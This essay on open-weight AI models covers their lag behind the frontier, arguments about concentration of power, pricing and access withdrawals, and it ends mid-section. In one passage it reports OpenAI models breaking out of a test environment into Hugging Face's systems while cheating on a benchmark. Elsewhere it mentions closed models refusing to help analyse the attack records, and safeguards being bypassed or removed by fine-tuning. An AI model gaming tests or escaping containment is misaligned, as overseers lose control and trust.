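# Open-weight AI models, concentration of power and the diversity of AI safety research

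## What is an open-weight model, and how close are the best ones to the frontier?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download such a model, run it, study it and change it. Meta brought the practice to a wide audience in July 2023 with Llama 2, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price, and open-weight models became front-page news.

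Supporters argue that a varied supply of open-weight models prevents a few companies from controlling AI and lets many more people study how to make it safe. Opponents answer that a capable model can help criminals as readily as researchers, and that nobody can take a published model back. How much either argument matters depends on how close these models are to the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, because a weak open model gives the public little power and criminals little help.

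### What the weights are, and what publishing them changes

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces the most likely next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction would have slightly improved the model's predictions. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. The code that does the arithmetic is fairly short and much of it is public, so most of the expense of making a model goes into producing its weights, and most of what distinguishes it from its rivals is in them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore treats access to the weights as a more pressing matter for governance than the wording of any licence.

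With a closed model, outsiders never get the weights. They send questions to a service run by the developer or a licensed host, whose computers work out the answers. When the weights are published, users can run the model themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the benefits. Users can host the model privately, so that no data goes back to the provider, adapt it to a particular task, pay only for computing power, and build on a base that no provider can alter or withdraw. Some users value this stability. *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter Interconnects, mentions AI researchers who stayed with an open model for weeks after its release because it was fast on their own machines and nobody would roll it back while they were working.

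The strongest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer and need a server full of specialised chips, which most users rent. Smaller ones fit on a good graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an estimate from August 2025 that these smaller models were a year or less behind the frontier.

Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might do this to teach a model its own record format. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, shows how much further training can change a model. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from additional training. The card lists a 50% improvement on the company's in-house coding test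 and more than double the earlier model's results on tests of exploiting security flaws. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's budget for this, but outsiders can work on the same file.

The method works equally well for removing safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harm. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes, which standard tests often failed to flag.

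Release is also irreversible, with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. If the developer of a closed model learns that people have found a way round its safeguards, it can patch them, ban the accounts involved or switch the model off. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all of these options when it publishes the weights, because copies circulate and run on private systems that nobody monitors. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds in its report on GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. Developers therefore have to take any precautions before release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*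 (2026).

### Closed, open-weight, fully open

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, while GLM-5.3 is open-weight, meaning that the public has its weights but not the data or training code that produced them. A fully open model comes with all three. The best-known fully open family is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. A public consortium in Switzerland has also released a fully open national model, trained on public supercomputers. Publishing the data lets outsiders check what a model learned from, and a group with enough computing power could repeat the training with one change.

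Many people call all of these models except the closed ones "open source", but others object. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the settled definition of the term for software, under which anyone may read, modify and redistribute the source code and use it for any purpose. A file of weights differs from source code because nobody can read it as a programmer reads a program, or rebuild the model from it. The OSI's definition for AI therefore also requires a detailed account of the training data, and its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* treats "open weights" and "Open Source AI" as separate terms. The browser maker Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the training-data information the definition requires. The looser label still makes practical sense, because people need the weights to adapt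 a model, and hardly anyone could afford to rerun the training even with that information. Mozilla itself still uses "open" for any model with downloadable weights.

Licences also differ in what they allow. Z.ai published a sister model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. Amazon's Ergo allows commercial use, fine-tuning and redistribution, but a company that sells access to AI models and belongs to a group earning more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. That restriction seems hard to reconcile with the OSI's rule against discriminating between users, and the missing data is a separate problem. People can also ignore licence terms. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military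 users used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

### Who publishes the leading models

Six companies outside the United States account for most of the strong open-weight releases of late 2026. Five are Chinese: Z.ai, Moonshot (Kimi K3, then K3.1 Pro), DeepSeek (the V4 series), Alibaba (the Qwen series) and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo). The sixth is Mistral, in France, whose newest release at the start of December was a small model for searching images, video and text. Chinese developers normally release their models' weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic have largely kept their most powerful models available only through their own services.

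There are many American open-weight models, but most come from companies that keep their best models closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss, in two sizes, on 5 August 2025 and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. Google publishes the Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini line, and released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Meta, which had released the Llama models with open weights, launched Muse Spark as a closed service in April 2026, then turned back towards open release in August with Muse Glimmer, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta to release new AI model's weights*. Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*.

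Amazon released Ergo, the newest sizeable open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Its scores give a rough idea of how far American open models trail the rest. It scores 38 on the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 46.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Amazon's own software-engineering test, it scores 65.4, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of the newcomers' progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. The trained model picks up much of the stronger model's skill without the full cost of developing it. Distillation requires only the answers, so it works on closed models as well as open ones. How much the Chinese developers have gained by distilling American models is disputed.

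### How far behind they are

The gap is usually measured as a lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The number of days since then is that day's lag, and four months is the average of these lags. Over the same period, the best open-weight model scored 8 points below the best model of any kind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

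The measured lag depends heavily on the words "not significantly better". Because each score has an error margin, Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the refits, which is a generous test. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so by raw score it was between five and eight months behind on its release day.

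AISI ran its own tests of a narrower ability, carrying out cyberattacks. It gave each model 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these requires 32 successive steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months. It considers the network result weaker evidence, since it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task.

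AISI's and Epoch's estimates of how far open models lag the frontier have moved in opposite directions. AISI's estimate was six to ten months for the open models of early and mid 2025 and has since fallen, while Epoch's estimate of four months is slightly above the average of three between January 2023 and October 2025. These trends don't contradict each other, because general ability and hacking skill need not move together.

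CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs its own evaluations and plots the most capable American models against the most capable Chinese ones over time. This also compares closed models with open ones, but only because the leading Chinese models it has tested are open-weight. In September 2026 CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged the leading US systems by around four months, a figure The Straits Times reported in the context of cyber tasks in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, estimated a gap of six to seven months for the same model, also on cyber tasks. Estimates like these are probably only precise to within two or three months.

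Other estimates are similar. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, in human working time. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, gave a lag of two to five months in its autumn report, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

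### Why the practical gap may be wider

Epoch thinks its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A plausible explanation is that their developers tune them more for tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is. Still, on Epoch's own test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which developers had less chance to practise for, open models were about seven months behind.

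The other reason is that the index covers only models with enough public test results, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, has restricted access to Mythos because the model is skilled at hacking. An open developer can therefore match every model on sale and still be some way behind the best models that exist.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far the frontier moved in that time. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, scoring 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. By then Claude Fable 5 stood at 60. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that the four-month result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

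On everyday work, the gap can be smaller than this suggests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Open models can also be cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For a task V4-Pro can do, a user could therefore make about seventy attempts for the price of one with Opus.

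## What is the argument for a diverse supply of open models?

The case for open-weight models combines an argument about power with an argument about safety research, and the two depend on different facts.

The argument about power has four premises:

1. Control of the most capable AI is gathering in a few companies.
2. This concentration is dangerous.
3. Publishing weights gives other people some of that control.
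4. They gain enough control to reduce the danger noticeably.

The argument about research has three:

5. Safety research at those companies is narrow.
6. Outsiders need weights to do safety research independently of the companies.
7. The outsiders' research differs from the companies' research in ways that help to make AI safer.

The two arguments rest on separate premises, and each fails if any of its premises is false. Someone could agree that a few companies control the best AI and that this is dangerous, but think that publishing weights changes little because training and running models still takes scarce chips. Someone else could agree that the companies' safety research is narrow, but think that outsiders could do their own research through supervised access to closed models.

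Even if all seven premises are true, it doesn't follow that developers should publish their most capable models. That also depends on how much harm people would do with them and whether a safer arrangement would bring the same benefits.

### How the argument developed

In 2023 a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps license their development. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that the proposal would make AI more dangerous. He reasoned that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a restricted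 service.

If only a few people have the full model, they have a large advantage, because they can fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next model. Everyone who wants power will try to join them, by training a model, stealing one or getting a job at a company that has one. Howard concluded that restricting access would keep powerful AI from ordinary people while rich or ruthless groups got it anyway, and that such groups could become more powerful than any state.

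Part of this argument is out of date. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which thousands of companies and most governments could afford. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost in the billions. The higher cost strengthens Howard's worry about concentration, since fewer groups can compete, but it weakens his claim that restriction is futile.

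In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would suit their own companies. He said the real catastrophe would be a small number of companies controlling AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He is especially worried about culture and democracy. In a speech at the United Nations in June 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he argued that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, that no assistant is unbiased, and that people need a wide choice of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. He also called the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons widely overstated, but he gave no evidence for this in the speech.

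Other advocates took the risks more seriously and tried to show that openness reduces them. In October 2023, Mozilla and Columbia University collected more than 1,800 signatures for a statement calling openness "an antidote not a poison". They then organised a series of meetings, including one in San Francisco in November 2024 that more than 45 researchers, engineers and officials attended. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. It concluded that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny, letting many groups fix problems for themselves and bringing people from different cultures into oversight. It also listed gaps in existing safety work, such as a shortage of multilingual tests and weak defences against attacks on AI agents.

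By 2026, one part of the research argument had become fairly uncontroversial. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities credits open-weight models with "unique benefits for research and customization" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), though the same passage links them to many incidents of misuse. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The document is about technical research, so it offers no support for the argument about power.

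### Three kinds of concentrated power

Advocates use "concentration of power" for three different things, and open models may help with some more than others.

Market power is the ability to charge high prices and keep rivals out because customers have nowhere else to go. The companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open-weight models, are mostly concerned with this kind of power. They argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among firms that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. A customer with its own copy of a model can't be locked in to a single provider.

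Gatekeeping power is the ability to decide who may use AI and on what terms. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that allowed the company's product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do advanced work only if a few companies let them.

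Governments can also restrict access to AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Maddyness. Security researchers and technology executives protested that the ban was harming efforts to protect the internet, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* (2026). A similar order would do little to stop people abroad from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

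Power over states and force is the ability to overpower a government, or to help a government overpower its rivals or its own people. Howard fears this kind of power when he writes about groups stronger than any state.

How close an open model must be to the frontier depends on which of these powers it is meant to limit. A model several months behind can do a lot to limit market power, because no company can charge much for a task that a free model does nearly as well. It can also help someone whom a gatekeeper has shut out, if it is good enough for the job. In a conflict, though, a lead of a few months might decide who wins, and the side with the better model may also have far more chips to run it on. So even if open models bring prices down, that is very little evidence about whether they could stop someone from seizing power.

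### What "narrow" research means

Research can be narrow in several ways. A field may work on only a few of the questions that matter. It may favour work that helps with the next product over work that might be useful in ten years, which critics call myopic. Its researchers may also miss the same things because they use similar models, methods and assumptions.

Extra researchers are a useful check only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five teams has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same faulty test, the chance is still 20%. Real teams would fall in between. Outside research is therefore more useful if it differs from the companies' research, and a hundred outsiders who copied the companies' methods might add little.

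Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and governments would pool enough computing power and talent to work at the frontier. He admits that it would never match the budgets of the leading companies, but thinks that having less money could push it towards designs and safety techniques that those companies overlook. This is plausible, but he gives no examples.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic justified building powerful models by saying that nobody can properly understand the risks of AI without access to the best ones. Howard argues that if they are right, researchers who work elsewhere need access too. Open models only partly meet that need, because outsiders who use them still can't study the newest systems.

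Access to a closed model's answers is often a poor substitute for the model itself. François and colleagues point out that some closed services don't return the probabilities behind an answer, so researchers can't calculate some standard measures of accuracy. A developer can also change a closed model halfway through a study, or refuse a researcher's request. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the records of the attack, so it used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This shows that outsiders sometimes need models that nobody else controls, but because the work was an urgent investigation, it doesn't tell us much about whether outside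 research is more original.

### Why one open model would not be enough

A single open model would leave everyone dependent on whoever made it. At Meta, for example, leaders debated every week whether to publish Llama 2 before Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, decided to go ahead, and an industry of startups followed, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Then in April 2026 Meta launched its new flagship as a closed service. People could keep the Llama models they had downloaded, but old models fall further behind the frontier every month. LeCun, who had left Meta by then, said that no credible Western provider of open AI platforms remained, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. His claim seems unfair to Mistral, and Meta returned to open release in August, but a supply that depends on one executive's decision is fragile.

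The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition that promotes open-source AI, points out that the institutions behind open-weight models still make the core decisions about training data, objectives, design and evaluation. Fine-tuning can change a model a good deal, but it starts from those decisions. If thousands of products are built on the same model, an attack that works on one will probably work on many others. Howard cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warn that such a monoculture may make security worse.

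Researchers need more than one model to tell whether a surprising result is true of language models in general or is a quirk of one model's training.

LeCun's own remedy is Project Tapestry, on which he advises the AI Alliance. Participants around the world would train one shared model by exchanging updated weights, without handing over their data. Each country or company could then adapt the model to its own language and values. This would give people a choice of assistants, and the shared model would reflect many more sources than any company's model, but all the assistants would still inherit any flaws in the shared model.

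Diversity is also expensive. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks that a plurality of models could guard against "a single mode of thinking" and spread power, but asks who will pay for it. Programmers can donate their time to open-source software, but training a model requires expensive hardware and energy. Artzi notes that if open developers have relied heavily on distillation, they have benefited from money that the closed companies spent. Their models may also be less varied than they look, because models distilled from the same few closed systems could share those systems' blind spots.

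### The letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of the argument is a letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft, which Microsoft published on 24 July 2026. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 a week earlier, and officials in Washington had begun to talk about cracking down on Chinese AI. The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, more than 200 startups wrote to the administration two days before the letter was published, warning that restrictions on foreign models could hand a monopoly to the AI giants.

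The signatories say open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. On safety, they argue that open weights let many more people look for problems and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models are a legitimate concern.

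Some supporters of open models concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model once it is released and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength.

The safety case relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a bug. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, objects that nobody can read billions of weights. The public can test the model instead. The objection to the analogy is fair, but testing by many people is still worth something. The letter also gives less support to the argument about research diversity than to the one about power. The signatories want more people to examine models, but they don't claim that the leading companies' own research is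 narrow.

Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories to the letter on the first day, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google missing. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. None of the five Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models is on the list. Anthropic didn't sign either, and published a reply three days after the letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes this reply and "Pacing the Frontier", a separate appeal by employees of frontier companies.

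### Who gains, and why that doesn't settle it

Most people in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia can sell more chips when more companies train and run their own models. Artzi adds that customers who buy in small quantities are also less likely to design their own chips. Hugging Face's business is hosting models and data. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator both signed the letter, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Huxiu says they founded. On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and Axios reports that both are preparing to sell shares to the public. Cheap open models could reduce their profits just as investors begin to examine them closely.

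Academics have interests in this debate too. Artzi, a professor at Cornell, acknowledges that open models are a lifeline for his research and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind. LeCun worked for Meta when its strategy was to publish its models, and he now chairs a startup, AMI Labs. But a researcher's beliefs can also influence where he works. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that LeCun's standing allowed him to choose his employer, and that he may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself.

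A commercial interest in an argument doesn't show whether its premises are true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open-weight models are hard to control because nobody can revoke them after release. The argument helps his company, and it is also correct, as the signatories of the letter acknowledge. Similarly, Nvidia would profit if open models spread control of AI, but that doesn't show whether they do. People can check by looking at who uses the models, what they pay and what they can do without permission.

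People's interests help show what they are likely to exaggerate or leave out. The letter's signatories want a strong open ecosystem but don't say who would spend billions on training its best models. Google and OpenAI could sign without giving up much, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve a little more weight. Nvidia would probably benefit from as many open models as possible, yet when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter, he said the world also needs frontier closed models (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg said in August that the biggest risk of AI is one entity having too much control, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta returned to publishing weights that month, so his warning is less persuasive than it would have been in April, when Meta was launching a closed model.

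## How does releasing weights limit the power of the leading AI companies?

Publishing weights can weaken the leading companies' power over customers in four ways. Cheap open-weight alternatives limit what the companies can charge. Customers can also switch to an open-weight model if a company withdraws its own, use one for work that a company's rules forbid, or adapt one to needs that no company serves. The limit on prices affects market power, while the other three mostly affect gatekeeping power. It is less clear how much customers use these options, and most of the evidence concerns prices.

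### A ceiling on prices

The owner of a closed model decides who may sell access to it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any firm with suitable chips can sell access to it, unless the licence forbids this. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) explains that specialist hosts such as Groq, Cerebras and Together AI do so. Because they all offer the same models, they compete on speed and price, which pushes the price towards the cost of running the chips.

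The price difference can be very large. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.

A customer will leave a closed model for an open one if the saving is worth more than the loss of quality and the trouble of moving. The most a closed provider can charge is therefore the cost of hosting the open model, plus what the extra quality is worth to the customer, plus the cost of switching. The figures below are invented and apply to one batch of work, such as a million tokens.

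| | Routine work | Hardest work |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting cost of the open model | $1 | $1 |
| Value of the closed model's better quality | $4 | $20 |
| Cost of switching | $1 | $1 |
| Most the closed provider can charge | $6 | $22 |

For routine work, such as sorting customers' emails, a slightly worse model makes a few more mistakes. If the closed provider charged $7 for this, an open model would cost the customer only $6, counting $1 for hosting, $1 for switching and $4 for the extra mistakes. For the hardest work, such as finding a fault that would otherwise take an engineer days, the better model is worth so much that the provider could charge $22 before the customer leaves. An open model a few months behind the frontier therefore holds down the price of routine work but has little effect on the price of the most demanding work.

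The price ceiling changes as models improve. If a new open model cuts the value of the quality gap on routine work from $4 to $1, the ceiling falls from $6 to $3. If open developers stop releasing models while the closed companies keep improving theirs, the gap widens and the ceiling rises.

Closed companies can also raise the ceiling on their prices by making it harder for customers to leave. Krikorian (2026) argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that they are doing this through the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. A customer whose assistant has built up months of memory in one company's format will find it expensive to move. If that raised the switching cost from $1 to $5, the price ceiling for routine work would rise from $6 to $10, even though the open model's quality and price had not changed. Krikorian is Mozilla's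 chief technology officer, and Mozilla campaigns for open models, but his advice to store memory in a portable format makes sense whichever model a customer prefers.

A provider usually charges the same rate for easy and hard requests to the same model. In the example, it would lose all the routine work if it charged $22 and give up $16 on each hard batch if it charged $6. Providers can partly avoid this choice by selling several models. According to Taboga, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8.

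The price ceiling set by open models may not be what keeps prices down day to day, because closed companies also compete with one another. If that competition already holds the price of routine work at $5, a ceiling of $6 has no effect on it. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, thinks the ceiling is still valuable because companies behave more competitively when customers could leave, even if few do. He argues that if the leading companies all raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would move to open models. In the example, that would raise the price from $5 to $25, above the ceiling even for the hardest work. He compares open models to generic drugs, which force drug companies to make their profits on new treatments.

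Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, roughly twice as many as the median model. The full set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and only $712 with GLM-5.2. For any job that GLM-5.2 can do well enough, it puts a lower ceiling on the leading companies' prices than K3 does.

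The developer of an open model can raise its price too. DeepSeek increased its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. But other hosts can run the published weights, which limits how much DeepSeek can charge before customers buy the same model elsewhere.

### Have open models brought prices down?

The cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and about $0.40 in mid-2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The Mozilla report that the article summarises attributes much of the drop to Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, whose low prices in 2024 forced the rest of the market to respond.

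It is plausible that competition from open-weight models lowered the prices of closed ones, but the timing of price cuts alone can't prove it. Chips and the software that runs models also became more efficient, and closed companies were undercutting one another. A better test would compare the prices of closed models that had just gained a close open rival with the prices of those that hadn't.

*State of AI* (2026) studied prices and use on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach many companies' models through one interface. Models that cost 10% less were used only about 0.5–0.7% more. It concludes that closed providers keep their pricing power on important work. The estimate probably understates how much price affects use, because it compares different models, and expensive ones are often better. If one provider could raise its price by 10% and lose less than 1% of its use, its revenue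 would rise by about 9%, and it would have a strong incentive to keep raising prices.

Market prices are indirect evidence of what investors expect. Taboga found that between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the launch of Kimi K3, shares fell by 35.1% in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and by 17.1% in MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5% and those linked to Anthropic by 1.8%. Investors seem to have expected a strong new open model to hurt other companies selling nearly-frontier models much more than it would hurt the leaders.

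Taboga warns against treating these falls as the effect of K3 alone. They coincided with company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed war between the United States and Iran. The OpenAI and Anthropic futures also trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may be unreliable. He explains the pattern by arguing that the leaders offer established products, contracts that customers trust and enough capacity to serve those customers, as well as their models. In his view, an open rival therefore shifts profits within the industry without eliminating them.

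### A way out when a supplier withdraws a model

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for every customer on the evening of 12 June 2026, after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for Americans as well. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

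The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. Willison (2026) reports that he lost access at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 returned in late June for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Customers had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

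If an order cut off access to a closed model, a company with an open model ready could keep working. It would need a copy of the weights, its own chips or a host to run them on, and software already tested with the model. It would redirect its requests to the open model and accept somewhat worse answers. If the host then failed or came under pressure itself, the company could move the weights to another host.

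Most of Fable 5's customers had easier options. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and Willison received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Google were still selling their models. The episode is therefore strong evidence that customers need a second supplier, but weaker evidence that it has to be open. An open model would have mattered much more if the order had covered every leading American company. Foreign customers have the most reason to worry about such an order, since the June order specifically targeted them.

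Open weights can also let customers keep using a model after leaving its supplier. At least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted services, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese account of Mozilla's report. Companies responded by banning their staff from the services and running the weights on their own systems, which let them use a Chinese model without sending data to China.

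Few customers seem to switch suppliers, even when they can. In the mid-2025 survey reported in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, only 11% of teams had switched in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same company. Krikorian recommends keeping an open model ready for production even while relying on a closed one. Many developers may be partway there, because half of those in Mozilla's survey use both kinds, but using an open model doesn't mean a business could quickly move all its work to it.

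### Freedom from a supplier's rules

A closed provider can enforce its rules by training the model to refuse certain requests, running separate programs called classifiers that block or divert others, and closing customers' accounts. A customer who thinks a refusal is mistaken can only complain, rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

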